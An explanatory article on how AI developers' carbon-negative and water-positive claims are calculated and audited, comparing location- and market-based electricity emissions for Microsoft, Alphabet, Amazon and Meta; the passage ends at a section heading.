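# Verifying net-positive environmental claims made by AI developers

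## What the companies promise and how the sums are built

A net-positive environmental claim is a company's statement that it, or something it sells, gives back more to the environment than it takes. In the AI industry these claims mostly concern greenhouse gases and fresh water. The data centres that train and run AI models draw large amounts of electricity from grids that still burn coal and gas. Many also use water for cooling, and building them adds emissions from making steel, concrete and chips. Becoming "carbon negative" or "water positive" while building at record speed is an ambitious promise, and whether a company has kept it depends heavily on how the company calculates the totals.

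The best-known pledges come from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. These companies together hold roughly two-thirds of the data-centre power capacity of the top fifteen operators that the financial firm Jefferies tracks, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals*. All four develop AI models, and Amazon also hosts work for Anthropic and OpenAI. eNCA's *Meta says 'reevaluating' 2030 net zero target amid AI buildout* (2026) cites a finding from the journal *Nature Sustainability* that 403 of the most powerful data centres in the United States use about two percent of the country's electricity and have a carbon footprint comparable to Denmark's.

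### One subtraction

All the claims depend on the same calculation. It starts with an organisation's footprint, which is the harm it does in a year, and subtracts whatever the organisation has bought, removed or restored to offset that harm.

Companies count emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (tCO2e), a unit that puts methane and other greenhouse gases on the same scale as carbon dioxide. They sort these emissions into three "scopes", which Microsoft (2020) explained when it announced its climate goal. Scope 1 is what a company emits directly, for instance from its trucks and generators. Scope 2 is what power stations emit to make the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 is everything else connected with the business, including making the servers, putting up the buildings, flying employees around, and generating the electricity that customers use to run the product. Scope 3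 is usually the biggest. Of the 16 million tonnes (Mt) that Microsoft expected to emit in 2020, 12 Mt were in scope 3, about 4 Mt in scope 2 and only 0.1 Mt in scope 1.

These terms describe different results of the subtraction. In common usage, a company is "carbon neutral" when it has bought enough carbon credits to match its emissions. A carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project elsewhere has, according to its developer, kept out of the air or removed from it. "Net zero" is stricter, at least as Microsoft defines it, because the company must remove as much carbon from the air as it emits. If it removes more than it emits, it is "carbon negative". A "water positive" company similarly claims to return more water than it consumes, so "negative" and "positive" both describe a surplus here.

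Suppose a cloud company emits 100 units, of which 2 come from its generators, 40 from the electricity it buys and 58 from its suppliers and buildings. It has signed contracts for wind and solar power, and one accepted accounting method lets it treat most of its electricity as clean, which reduces the 40 to 10. It buys 12 credits, nine from a project that pays landowners not to fell trees and three from a project that removes carbon dioxide from the air and stores it. The company also sells route-planning software, and estimates that its customers burned 150 units less fuel because of it.

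| What the company counts | Footprint | Subtracted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scopes 1 and 2, clean-power contracts recognised, all credits | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| The same, but only the removal credits | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| All three scopes, contracts recognised, all credits | 70 | 12 | 58 |
| All three scopes, average grid electricity, all credits | 100 | 12 | 88 |
| All three scopes, average grid electricity, customers' savings instead of credits | 100 | 150 | −50 |
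| The same, with a more cautious guess at the savings | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The company's fuel use, purchases and construction are the same in every row. It can use the top row to advertise carbon-neutral operations and the fifth to say that its technology does more good than harm.

The total depends heavily on which emissions a company counts. Counting only scopes 1 and 2 leaves out 58 of the 100 units, and companies that do this usually use the phrase "our operations". The method for counting electricity emissions matters almost as much. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, while the market-based method uses the contracts and certificates the company has bought. The results can differ widely. Meta's 2025 footprint was 11.9 Mt with its contracts counted and 21.7 Mt without them (Clancy, 2026, *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset*).

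The result also depends on the quality of what the company subtracts. Microsoft's example in 2020 was paying a landowner not to cut down trees. That may well be worth paying for, but it takes no carbon dioxide out of the air, so the buyer's emissions remain there. Removal credits do take carbon dioxide out, though a fire can release what a new forest has stored. Carbon dioxide stored deep underground is much less likely to escape.

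All of these claims depend on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise. The forest credit is worth a tonne only if the landowner would have felled the trees without it. The software saved 150 units only if drivers would otherwise have taken the worse route. The wind contract changes what the grid emits only if the wind farm needed the company's money, a condition usually called additionality. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so somebody has to estimate it, usually the party that gains from a large number. The foreword to Microsoft's latest environmental report, *Responsibly building the AI future* (Smith and Nakagawa, 2026), sets the company's reported emissions beside a modelled line for what they might have been without four of its own measures. According to a note, the estimate is "directional in nature" and shouldn't be added to other claims of reductions or removals.

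### The pledges and where they stand

Microsoft made the most ambitious carbon pledge of the four. In January 2020 it announced that "by 2030 Microsoft will be carbon negative", and said it would cut emissions across all three scopes by more than half and remove more than the remainder. By 2050 it would also remove all the carbon it had emitted "either directly or by electrical consumption" since its founding in 1975. This wording excludes scope 3 emissions from the 2050 promise, although the 2030 promise includes them.

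Microsoft had called itself carbon neutral since 2012, but in the same announcement its executives acknowledged that it had done so mainly by paying others to avoid emissions. They also wrote that, apart from employee travel, it had not calculated its scope 3 emissions as thoroughly as its other emissions. Based on the company's figures for 2020, its carbon neutral claim had covered about a quarter of its footprint.

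A water pledge followed in September 2020, when Microsoft promised that by 2030 its direct operations would replenish more water than they consume. The company has since tightened the wording. Its current page of commitments, *Advancing sustainability*, promises to replenish more than it withdraws, a larger quantity because it includes water that is later returned. Smith and Nakagawa report that Microsoft passed this mark worldwide for the first time in its 2025 fiscal year. But its total carbon emissions rose 25% that year, partly because it paused its use of one kind of cheap electricity certificate. The two executives insist that they are not lowering their ambition, but when Axios asked in July 2026 whether the 2030 carbon goal was on track, Nakagawa, the chief sustainability officer, declined to reaffirm it directly.

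Google has the longest history here and is the only one of the four to have dropped a claim it was already making. It called itself carbon neutral from 2007 because it bought credits to match the emissions of its buildings, data centres and business travel. In September 2020, its chief executive announced in *Google's third decade of climate action* (Pichai, 2020) that the company had also bought offsets for its operational emissions from before 2007, so that its "lifetime net carbon footprint is now zero". That footprint excluded the supply chain. *Realizing a Carbon-Free Future* (2020), a longer Google paper from the same month, describes the company as carbon neutral "in our operations" since 2007, while Pichai's post makes the same claim without those three words.

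Four years later Google gave up the status. It had ended its mass purchase of cheap offsets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Is No Longer Claiming to Be Carbon Neutral* (2024), and wrote in its environmental report, "Starting in 2023, we're no longer maintaining operational carbon neutrality."

The two remaining goals, which Google (2021) set for 2030, are net-zero emissions across its operations and value chain, and carbon-free energy around the clock. According to Google's *Net-zero carbon*, the company would meet the first by halving its emissions from their 2019 level and neutralising the rest with carbon removal. The energy goal responds to a weakness in annual matching, which Google has done since 2017. If a company only has to buy as much clean power as it uses over a year, extra solar power at noon can cancel out gas-fired power at midnight. Google aims to match its use with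 carbon-free energy in every hour, on every grid where it operates.

Google doesn't look close to either goal. Its emissions have risen more than 80% since 2019, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*, against a target of a 50% cut. The company hasn't withdrawn the goals, but it has softened its language about them. Its chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, calls them "moonshots" that were "intentionally aspirational" from the start and says that reaching them is "getting harder". Google also aims by 2030 to replenish 120% of the fresh water it consumes, and it replenished roughly 78% in 2025.

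Amazon gave itself a decade longer. Its Climate Pledge, which it co-founded in 2019 and which 656 organisations have now signed, commits it to net-zero carbon by 2040 "across our global operations". "Operations" is broader than usual here, because the footprint that Amazon sets against the goal in its 2025 sustainability report includes its suppliers, who account for 76% of it. But the goal as worded has no figure for how far emissions must fall before the company neutralises the rest, and it allows more ways of neutralising them than Google's does. Besides removal, these include "super pollutant abatement", which generally means preventing or destroying potent gases such as methane. That is avoidance, which wouldn't count towards net zero under Microsoft's definition.

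Amazon is keeping its pledge to reach net zero by 2040, although its emissions are 58% above the 2019 baseline, according to Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge*. Its sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, told McDonnell (2026), in *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*, that they will keep rising for years. That is consistent with a 2040 target, but it would not be with a 2030 one. Amazon also promises that its data centres will return more water than they use by 2030. It reports 75% progress towards that goal and 120% towards a separate goal for its operations in India.

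In 2020, Meta promised net-zero emissions across its whole value chain in 2030, and it also aims to be water positive that year. On 19 November 2026 it became the first of the four to say publicly that it may move a date. Two executives wrote in the introduction to its annual sustainability report that they were re-evaluating the company's timelines, "including the 2030 timeframe for our net-zero emissions goal". They explained that they had planned for steady growth and falling clean-energy costs. They gave no date for a decision.

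Meta's net emissions rose 45% in 2025. One of its supporting goals is to keep scope 3 emissions no higher than in 2021, but Clancy reports that they are now more than 105% above that level. Meta still lists both 2030 goals on its sustainability site and calls them "big bets".

### Three claims that sound alike

Companies, and people who write about them, tend to run together three statements that need quite different evidence.

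One kind of claim is that a company's operations are neutral. Meta's *2025 Responsible Business Practices Report* (2025) states that the company has maintained net-zero emissions in its operations since 2020, but a footnote limits this to scopes 1 and 2. Meta can therefore make the claim every year without contradiction while its total footprint climbs, because the claim excludes emissions from the chips, steel and concrete for its new data centres.

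Another promise is that the company gives back more than it takes. This requires a surplus, and a claim about the whole company also requires counting its full footprint. None of the four companies says it has achieved this for carbon. For water, Microsoft says it did so worldwide for one year, and Amazon says it has done so in India.

The last claim is that AI helps the climate more than it harms it. Brandt writes that nine Google products, including smart thermostats and fuel-saving routes in Google Maps, helped other people cut emissions by about 41 Mt in 2025, roughly three times Google's own emissions. These are avoided emissions, estimated by comparison with what would have happened without the products. They occur in other people's cars and houses, so they don't reduce Google's own footprint. The ratio also depends on what Google calls its "ambition-based" footprint, which leaves out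 some of its scope 3 emissions. And because the nine products are only part of Google's AI, and not all of them are obviously AI, the ratio is weak evidence about AI in general. When Smith and Nakagawa write that Microsoft's aim is "to build technology that gives more than it uses", it is hard to tell whether they mean in the company's own accounts or its customers'.

### What verifying means

Verifying one of these claims can mean checking that the figure follows the stated rules, which is ordinary accounting work for a competent auditor. For the invented cloud company, the auditor would check the meter readings, fuel bills and wind contracts, and confirm that the 12 credits had been cancelled in the company's name so that no one else could use them.

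It can also mean asking whether the rules measure the right thing. Receipts don't help much in disputes over where the boundary should go, or whether a solar contract in one place should cancel coal power in another. Microsoft changed course in 2020 over a question of this kind. Its executives did not say they had miscounted their offsets, but concluded that "neutral", as companies commonly used the word, was "not enough to address the world's needs".

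Verification can also mean checking whether the benefit is real. This takes evidence from outside the company's books, such as how power stations responded to the purchase, what happened to similar forests that nobody paid to protect, and how much more water is in the river. The invented company could have every certificate in order and a clean report from its auditor. But if the landowners never meant to fell their trees, nine of its twelve credits represent no real benefit, and its operations are nine units short of neutral.

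## Company accounts: electricity emissions counted in two ways

The invented cloud company cut its reported electricity emissions from 40 units to 10 by counting its wind and solar contracts. In their latest accounts, the real companies Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which owns Google, together report 49 Mt of emissions from the electricity they buy by one method and about 9 Mt by the other. Both figures comply with the rules, and the headline footprints use the smaller one.

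The rules come from the GHG Protocol, a set of accounting standards that the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development publish. A company that operates anywhere with a market in clean-power contracts must report its scope 2 emissions by both methods. According to the guidance, most companies now have two scope 2 figures.

### The two calculations

To calculate the location-based figure, a company multiplies the megawatt-hours (MWh) it used on each grid by the average emissions per MWh of that grid's power stations.

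*Location-based emissions = MWh used on each grid × that grid's average emissions per MWh, added up over all grids*

Accountants often call this factor the "grid average", according to Deloitte's *Process for Calculating GHG Emissions*. Green-e (2025), a certification programme for renewable electricity, explains that the factor does not depend on who has bought which plant's output.

The market-based figure starts from the same MWh, but the company matches each one to the most precise emission factor it has. Keslio's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Guidance*, a commercial glossary of the rules, ranks certificates, contracts with particular plants and the electricity supplier's own published rate highest. For electricity that none of these covers, the company uses the "residual mix", the average for power nobody has claimed. If no one publishes a residual mix, the company uses the ordinary grid average.

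*Market-based emissions = (MWh under each contract or certificate × that source's emissions per MWh) + (remaining MWh × residual-mix emissions per MWh)*

Wind and solar power count as zero, so for a company with many renewable contracts only the remainder matters.

A hypothetical data centre uses 1.3 million MWh a year, about as much as Microsoft's own data centres in Dublin used in the year to June 2025, according to Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). The other numbers in this example are made up. The local grid emits 0.25 tonnes per MWh on average, and its residual mix emits 0.40. The operator has a long-term contract with a wind farm for 900,000 MWh and has bought separate certificates for another 300,000 MWh from wind farms that were already running.

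| Method | Calculation | Tonnes of CO2e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location-based | 1,300,000 × 0.25 | 325,000 |
| Market-based, wind contract and separate certificates | 100,000 × 0.40 | 40,000 |
| Market-based, wind contract only | 400,000 × 0.40 | 160,000 |
| Market-based, wind contract only, no residual mix available | 400,000 × 0.25 | 100,000 |

The servers draw the same power from the same grid in every row of the table. The market-based figure quadruples when the company gives up the separate certificates, then falls by more than a third if no residual mix is available.

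The residual mix prevents two customers from counting the same wind power. Suppose a small grid produces 10 million MWh in a year, 4 million from wind and 6 million from gas plants that emit 0.40 tonnes per MWh. The grid emits 2.4 Mt, an average of 0.24 tonnes per MWh. A cloud company uses 4 million MWh, buys all the wind certificates and reports zero emissions. If the other customers apply the grid average to their 6 million MWh, they report 1.44 Mt, and 0.96 Mt goes unreported because they have counted wind power that the cloud company already claimed. The residual mix excludes that wind from the average, so the other customers use 0.40 tonnes per MWh and the reported total is 2.4 Mt.

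The Association of Issuing Bodies publishes a comprehensive residual mix for Europe, but most other regions lack one. Alphabet acknowledges in the schedules attached to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on its 2025 figures that, without residual factors outside Europe, its method "may result in double counting between electricity consumers". Nearly three-quarters of Alphabet's electricity use is in North America. Microsoft also applies residual factors only in Europe. Amazon does slightly better because it uses Green-e's residual mix for the United States, but that mix removes only the sales that Green-e has certified. Amazon notes in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on its own accounts that complete American factors do not yet exist.

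The gap probably distorts the big buyers' scope 2 figures less than other customers'. Residual factors apply only to electricity not covered by a contract, and Microsoft uses almost no such electricity in North America. The double counting is mostly in the accounts of ordinary customers who use the grid average, because that average still includes the wind and solar power that technology companies have claimed.

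### What a certificate proves

An energy attribute certificate records that a particular plant generated one MWh. Certificates for renewable power are called renewable energy certificates in the US and guarantees of origin in Europe. Whoever holds a certificate has the right to claim the clean power, and must cancel the certificate when making the claim. A company that sells the certificates from its own rooftop solar panels therefore can't claim to run on that solar power.

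Companies often get certificates through a power purchase agreement, a long contract to buy a wind or solar farm's electricity with the certificates included. The farm's developer can use the promised income to seek a bank loan for construction. Some utilities sell green tariffs that work in a similar way.

A company can also buy the certificates on their own, which takes little commitment on the spot market. These "unbundled" certificates often come from plants that have been running for years, while the electricity goes to somebody else. Certificates must meet minimum quality criteria and come from a suitable period and market before a company may count them as zero. But the criteria don't include additionality, so a certificate from an old dam reduces the market-based figure by the same amount per MWh as a contract that got a new wind farm built.

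Microsoft defines a "spot" certificate as one that is unbundled, does not come through a utility contract, and belongs to a deal that delivers its full volume within two years. Unbundled certificates delivered over a longer period can therefore still count among its "long-term contracts for environmental attributes". Microsoft's published totals do not separate these certificates from power purchase agreements, so it is not clear from the totals how many it holds.

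### The figures for four companies

The gap between the two methods is wide at all four companies. The table gives millions of tonnes.

| Company and period | Scope 2, location-based | Scope 2, market-based | All scopes, contracts counted | All scopes, grid average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 | 21.1 | 30.4 |
| Alphabet, 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
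| Amazon, 2025 | 21.82 | 3.74 | 80.9 | 98.9 |
| Meta, scope 2 for 2024, all scopes for 2025 | 5.97 | 0.001 | 11.9 | 21.7 |

Meta publishes a total on the grid-average basis. For the other three companies, the last column replaces the scope 2 figure in the company's total with the grid-average one. These totals are probably somewhat low, because the companies also use contracts to reduce their scope 3 figures for producing fuel and transmitting power, and the column does not adjust those.

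Amazon has the largest location-based figure, but its electricity also runs warehouses and shops. Alphabet's figure comes much closer to measuring data centres alone, since they used 97% of the company's electricity. Amazon gives its location-based total only in a footnote to the schedule.

Meta's gap is the most extreme. According to Meta's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* (2025), its 2024 scope 2 emissions were 5,967,348 tonnes by location and 1,358 tonnes by market, a ratio of about 4,400 to one. Its claim to net-zero operations uses the market-based figure, so Meta had to neutralise only its market-based scope 1 and 2 emissions, which were 48,826 tonnes in 2024 according to its *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025). With location-based electricity, it would have had to neutralise about 6 million tonnes, more than a hundred times as much.

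Clancy reports that Meta's footprint from electricity grew almost 38% in 2025, in line with a 35% rise in power consumption. A 38% rise in the market-based figure would be only about 500 tonnes, so she is almost certainly describing the location-based one, which would then have reached about 8.2 Mt. Meta's two totals for 2025 differ by more than that, 9.8 Mt, so its contracts seem to reduce some of its scope 3 emissions too.

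### Microsoft's tenfold rise

Between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2024, Microsoft's location-based electricity emissions more than doubled, from 4.3 Mt to 10.0 Mt, while its market-based emissions fell from 0.46 Mt to 0.26 Mt. In fiscal 2025 the market-based figure rose more than tenfold, to 2.71 Mt, and the location-based figure rose 21%, slightly less than the 24% growth in electricity use.

The main reason for the tenfold rise is that Microsoft stopped buying spot certificates in February 2025. It also left them out of its accounts for the whole fiscal year, which began in July 2024, but kept them in the figures for earlier years, so the rise is measured against a year that included them.

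In fiscal 2024, Microsoft's long-term contracts and spot certificates together matched all 29.8 million MWh it used. Its "direct" renewable share, which leaves out spot certificates but includes renewable power already on the grid, was 78%. Long-term contracts therefore covered at most 78%, so spot certificates covered at least 22%, or about 6.6 million MWh.

Almost all of the increase came from outside North America:

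| Region | Electricity used, fiscal 2025 (million MWh) | Market-based, fiscal 2024 (t) | Market-based, fiscal 2025 (t) | Location-based, fiscal 2025 (t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North America | 20.9 | 1,325 | 1,232 | 6,273,714 |
| Europe, Middle East, Africa | 10.0 | 25,052 | 623,832 | 2,535,347 |
| Asia | 5.5 | 232,566 | 2,048,573 | 3,140,476 |
| Latin America | 0.7 | 147 | 33,791 | 81,019 |

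Asia accounts for about three-quarters of the rise. Microsoft evidently had long-term contracts for its North American data centres and had been using short-term certificates to fill gaps elsewhere. The North American row is also odd, because it shows only 1,232 tonnes for more than half of the company's electricity, while the average method gives over 6 million tonnes.

Microsoft describes the certificates it gave up as "non-additional" in its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) and explains that it would rather spend the money on bringing new power to the grid. The report refers to "pausing" their use, although the fact sheet calls the programme discontinued. Microsoft has also stopped buying carbon removal credits from existing projects for annual neutrality, and it no longer tracks a carbon neutral metric. It concedes that the change may temporarily leave it short of the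 neutral status it had claimed since 2012.

This looks like an improvement in practice that made the headline figure worse. The company's total emissions rose 25% by its own criteria. If its market-based scope 2 emissions had stayed at the 2024 level, the rise would have been about 10%. If electricity had been counted by the location-based method in both years, it would have been about 14%. The market-based totals had understated growth for years, then overstated it in a single year.

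### How a company gets to 100% renewable

Microsoft reported that it had matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy in the same year that its market-based emissions jumped. Of the 37.0 million MWh it used, its own generation and long-term contracts covered 34.5 million, or 93%. Renewable power already on the local grids supplied the remaining 2.5 million.

Microsoft counts the grid's own wind and hydropower only where a utility or government cancels certificates on behalf of all customers, or where nobody can buy certificates or make a separate claim. Where it has no data, it counts none. These limits make the count less arbitrary, but Microsoft did nothing to add that power to the grid, and its own definition describes the grid share as outside its "control or influence".

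The 100% is hard to reconcile with the reported 2.71 Mt of emissions. If only 2.5 million MWh had lacked a contract, their emissions would have had to average 1.09 tonnes per MWh. That is as much as a very dirty coal plant emits and far above the averages for Microsoft's grids, which range from 0.12 in Latin America to 0.57 in Asia. At those regional averages, it would take about 6 million MWh without a contract to reach the reported emissions. The most likely explanation is that some of the 34.5 million MWh came from contracts in markets where Microsoft had more clean power than it needed. A surplus in Texas can count towards a global percentage without reducing market-based emissions in India.

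Alphabet calculates its 100% renewable figure from 33.0 million MWh of contracts and 10.6 million MWh of renewable power already on the grids, a much larger grid share than Microsoft's. The contracts count towards the total regardless of where Alphabet used the electricity. Alphabet explains that it can't buy much renewable power in a few places, so it buys extra where supply is plentiful. Yet the schedules also show that the renewable electricity allocated to the regions where Alphabet used power was 36.2 million of 43.6 million MWh, or 83%. In Asia-Pacific the share was only 15%.

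As a result, Asia-Pacific uses about a tenth of Alphabet's electricity but accounts for two-thirds of its market-based scope 2 emissions. S&P Global (2026) attributes Google's difficulty there partly to a lack of land for wind and solar farms in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan.

Amazon also reports a 100% match, for the third year running. According to an endnote, it calculates this by adding the output of the projects it has enabled to the renewable power on the grids where it operates, then dividing by its worldwide electricity use. It aims to buy on the same grids where it uses power but may buy elsewhere when that isn't feasible. The 42 gigawatts of carbon-free capacity it advertises include projects still under development, so that number doesn't measure what it can claim today.

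These percentages are also annual totals, so they have the same weakness as annual matching. Trellis reports that Google began using time-stamped certificates in 2025, in line with a proposal to add hourly matching to the GHG Protocol's rules.

### Where the boundary falls

Companies also have some choice in how they count emissions outside Scope 2. Microsoft publishes two totals for fiscal 2025, 21.1 Mt under the GHG Protocol and 20.3 Mt under what it calls "management's criteria". It uses the lower total to track its 2030 goal.

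Microsoft's emissions total is 831,000 tonnes lower under its own criteria than under the GHG Protocol, and most of the difference comes from Xbox consoles and Surface computers. Under the GHG Protocol, Microsoft counts emissions from all the electricity that the devices it sold this year will use over their lifetimes, which gives 1.54 Mt. Under its own criteria, it uses telemetry to estimate the electricity that every device still in use consumed during the year, which gives 1.85 Mt. Subtracting the renewable electricity it has bought on its customers' behalf lowers this to 0.83 Mt. Certificates for cleaner aviation and shipping fuel account for most of the remaining difference.

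Microsoft had made the same kind of subtraction in fiscal 2022, but not in fiscal 2023 or 2024. Without the subtraction, the fiscal 2025 total on Microsoft's own criteria would have been 21.3 Mt, slightly above the GHG Protocol figure, and would have grown by 31% instead of 25%. While Microsoft was giving up one set of certificates for its data centres, it was applying other renewable purchases to the electricity its customers use at home. Neither total includes emissions from the power that other manufacturers' computers use to run Microsoft software.

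Google makes a larger adjustment. It put its "ambition-based" footprint, which it uses to track its climate goal, at about 14.5 Mt in 2025, while Alphabet's full figures under the GHG Protocol total 18.8 Mt. According to ESG Dive, the ambition-based footprint leaves out some food purchases and some goods and services that Google considers "peripheral" to its core operations or hard for it to influence. Google also subtracts certificates for aviation fuel and for part of its suppliers' electricity.

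Some of these exclusions are defensible, since a target works better when it covers emissions the company can influence. But a company claiming to give back more than it takes should also count emissions that are hard to influence, because they are just as real. The exclusions also make comparisons look more favorable. The 41 Mt of emissions that Google credits its products with preventing is about three times Alphabet's market-based footprint with the exclusions, but only about twice its full market-based footprint and about 1.3 times its full location-based footprint.

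Companies also draw the line between scopes 2 and 3 differently. When Google rents space in another company's data centre, it counts emissions from the electricity for its servers in scope 2, but puts those from cooling and lighting, about 0.56 Mt in 2025, in scope 3. Microsoft includes the buildings it leases in scopes 1 and 2. The effect on either company's total is small, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences between their scope 2 figures.

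### Why the totals are rising

All four companies reported higher total emissions in their latest accounts. Microsoft's rose 25%, and Clancy reports increases of 16% for Amazon, 18% for Google and 45% for Meta. Harder (2026), in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*, links Meta's increase to its building of AI infrastructure.

The clearest common cause is construction. Companies record the emissions from making servers and buildings as "capital goods", a scope 3 category, in the year of purchase. These emissions rose 44% at Microsoft, 43% at Amazon and 58% at Meta. Alphabet combines them with the emissions from using its devices, for commercial confidentiality. The combined category was 9.0 Mt of its 15.9 Mt of scope 3 emissions. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* attributes much of Google's scope 3 increase to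 AI infrastructure.

The precision of these figures varies. Microsoft used supplier data for 78% of its capital goods emissions, while Alphabet used it for only about 7% and relies more on models of its hardware and estimates from spending. Alphabet's total may still be right, but a change of a few percent from one year to the next may not be meaningful.

Electricity added less to the totals than construction did at every company except Microsoft, where the two contributed almost equally. Electricity's smaller contribution is largely due to how the companies count it. Amazon's market-based scope 2 emissions rose 34%. The company attributes this to its data centres, and to electric vans and the electrification of buildings, which move emissions from scope 1 to scope 2. Its total emissions per dollar of revenue also rose, from 109.0 to 112.8 grams. McDonnell notes that this was the first increase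 since Amazon began tracking the measure in 2019.

Google's electricity use grew 37%, but its market-based scope 2 emissions fell 3%. Brandt estimates that clean-energy purchases and more efficient hardware and software avoided more than 58 Mt of emissions in 2025, four times Google's ambition-based footprint. This estimate also depends on a counterfactual that the company chose.

### What each method is good for

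The case for the market-based method is that it rewards buying clean power. Suppose two companies run identical data centres on the same grid, and one of them signs the contract that gets a new wind farm built. Their location-based emissions will still be the same, because the wind farm lowers the grid average slightly for both. If technology companies' contracts do lead to new plants, the location-based method leaves out one of the most useful things those companies do. The GHG Protocol keeps both figures because each reflects different risks and opportunities.

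The weakness of the market-based method is that it treats good and bad purchases alike. The official order of emission factors ranks them by precision and, as Keslio points out, doesn't rank procurement choices. The rules would have allowed Microsoft to keep buying spot certificates and reporting a few hundred thousand tonnes. Anyone who ranked companies by their market-based emissions would have marked Microsoft down for adopting a stricter practice.

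In a Computer Weekly article about Google's earlier accounts, Ressel of the Kairos Fellowship, a campaign group, accused the company of using clean energy bought elsewhere "to obscure real emissions". Google rejected the group's findings. Google's 2025 accounts give both market-based and location-based figures by region, so the charge that it reports only market-based emissions doesn't hold for them. The criticism is fairer when applied to the company's headline claim of a 2% cut in operational emissions, which relies on the market-based method.

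The location-based method counts emissions from the grids that a company actually uses. A company can reduce this figure by using less electricity or by building on cleaner grids, and the figure also falls as the grids themselves get cleaner. In North America, Google's electricity averages about 0.36 tonnes per MWh by this method and Microsoft's 0.30, so Google seems to have put more of its load on dirtier grids. In the market-based accounts, which reflect electricity contracts, both companies' North American emissions are a small fraction of their location-based emissions, and the effect of their choice of sites largely disappears.

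But the location-based figure is also an estimate. Microsoft's accounts for fiscal 2025 use 2023 emission factors for the United States and 2022 factors for many other countries. If those grids have become cleaner since, the figure is too high. An annual average also doesn't show which power stations generate more when a new data centre opens, and those may be much dirtier or much cleaner than the average.

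If a company promises to remove more carbon than it emits, the accounting method affects how much it must remove. Microsoft specifies market-based accounting for its 2030 goal. At fiscal 2025 levels, it would have to remove more than 20.3 Mt in a year to be carbon negative, or more than 29.6 Mt if it used grid-average emissions. Its 2050 promise, which covers emissions back to 1975, doesn't specify a method. From fiscal 2020 to 2025, Microsoft's electricity emissions total 4.5 Mt with market-based accounting and 45.8 Mt with the grid average.

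## Auditors' statements: what has been checked and what has not

Deloitte reviewed both of Microsoft's figures for its fiscal 2025 electricity emissions, 12.03 Mt (location-based) and 2.71 Mt (market-based), and isn't aware of any material change needed to either. The figures follow different accounting rules, and Deloitte checked each figure against the rules that apply to it. An auditor doesn't decide which rules give the better picture. Auditors also check a company's footprint much more thoroughly than the benefits it subtracts from that footprint, and a net-positive claim depends on both.

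### How assurance works

In an assurance engagement, an accountant or other outside specialist checks some of a company's figures and gives a written conclusion for people who can't inspect the records themselves. The company's management prepares the figures and states the rules it followed, called the criteria. The specialist then gathers evidence on whether the figures follow those rules.

The audited company chooses and pays its auditor. According to Apex's *Independent Limited Assurance Statement*, for example, Meta engaged Apex, an environmental consultancy, to check its emissions, energy and water data for 2022. As in financial auditing, a firm that objects too often may lose the client, and professional rules on independence exist to guard against this. In a statement on renewable energy for Amazon's devices, Apex (2026) declares that nobody on its team has a business relationship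 with Amazon beyond the assignment. But only a few firms do this work for the largest AI companies. Ernst & Young has reviewed figures for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and Apex has worked for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

The company also decides which figures to submit, which probably matters more than the fee. On its page for *Alphabet’s 2026 (FY2025) Environmental Indicators Assurance Letter* (2026), Google describes the figures as "select" emissions, energy and water metrics.

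Auditors can give limited assurance, which American accountants call a "review", or reasonable assurance, a higher level that they call an "examination". Suppose the operator of a data centre reports that it used 1.3 million MWh. In a review, the accountant asks the staff how they collected the number, compares it with last year's total and with the number of servers, and looks further if something doesn't fit. In an examination, the accountant would also test the systems that carry readings from the meter to the final total, and would check a much larger sample against the bills.

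Accountants call these comparisons "analytical procedures". For example, Microsoft's electricity use rose 24% in fiscal 2025 and its location-based emissions rose 21%, which is plausible if the grids it uses became slightly cleaner. A tenfold rise in market-based emissions would prompt questions, and Microsoft's explanation is that it stopped counting spot certificates.

After an examination, the accountant gives an opinion that the figures follow the criteria "in all material respects", but after a review writes only that "we are not aware of any material modifications that should be made". In the statement on Alphabet, Ernst & Young adds that a review gives no assurance that the firm learned of every significant matter an examination would disclose.

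An error is "material" if it is large enough to matter to readers. Neither Deloitte nor Ernst & Young gives its threshold in these statements. A threshold of 5% of Microsoft's total, for example, would be about a million tonnes, six times the company's scope 1 emissions. But accountants often set separate thresholds for separate figures, so the threshold for a small item may be much lower.

### Microsoft: Deloitte's review of 9 July 2026

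Deloitte's statement in Microsoft's fact sheet is a review of management's assertion that Section 1 follows the listed criteria for the year to June 2025. Section 1 contains emissions in all three scopes, calculated both by the GHG Protocol's rules and by Microsoft's own, and totals for energy, water, waste, packaging and protected land.

Deloitte made inquiries and comparisons. For a selection of the figures, it also tested the arithmetic, compared the figures with underlying records or watched staff collect the data. Deloitte itself lists these checks with "or", so a figure in the selection may have had only one of them.

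Microsoft reports six years of emissions, but Deloitte's statement covers only the last, fiscal 2025. The 25% rise in total emissions is therefore measured from a figure that Deloitte did not review in its present form.

Deloitte also excludes targets and progress against them from its review. It reviewed Microsoft's figure of 100% direct renewable electricity, but it gives no assurance that the company has met any of its goals.

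The third exclusion is all of Section 2, which gives electricity and water use by region, and electricity use, water use and replenishment for individual data-centre locations. Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's emissions in North America but not its electricity use there, so a figure for emissions per MWh in the region, for example, relies partly on unreviewed data.

The exclusion matters most for water, because Microsoft claims to have replenished more than it withdrew worldwide. Deloitte reviewed the withdrawal total, but Section 1 has no replenishment total.

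Section 1 has no figure for carbon removal either, although Microsoft promises to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030. The company used to submit a similar figure. Apex's verification of the fiscal 2020 data, also with limited assurance, covered the total number of carbon credits that Microsoft had bought.

### Alphabet: Ernst & Young's review of 22 June 2026

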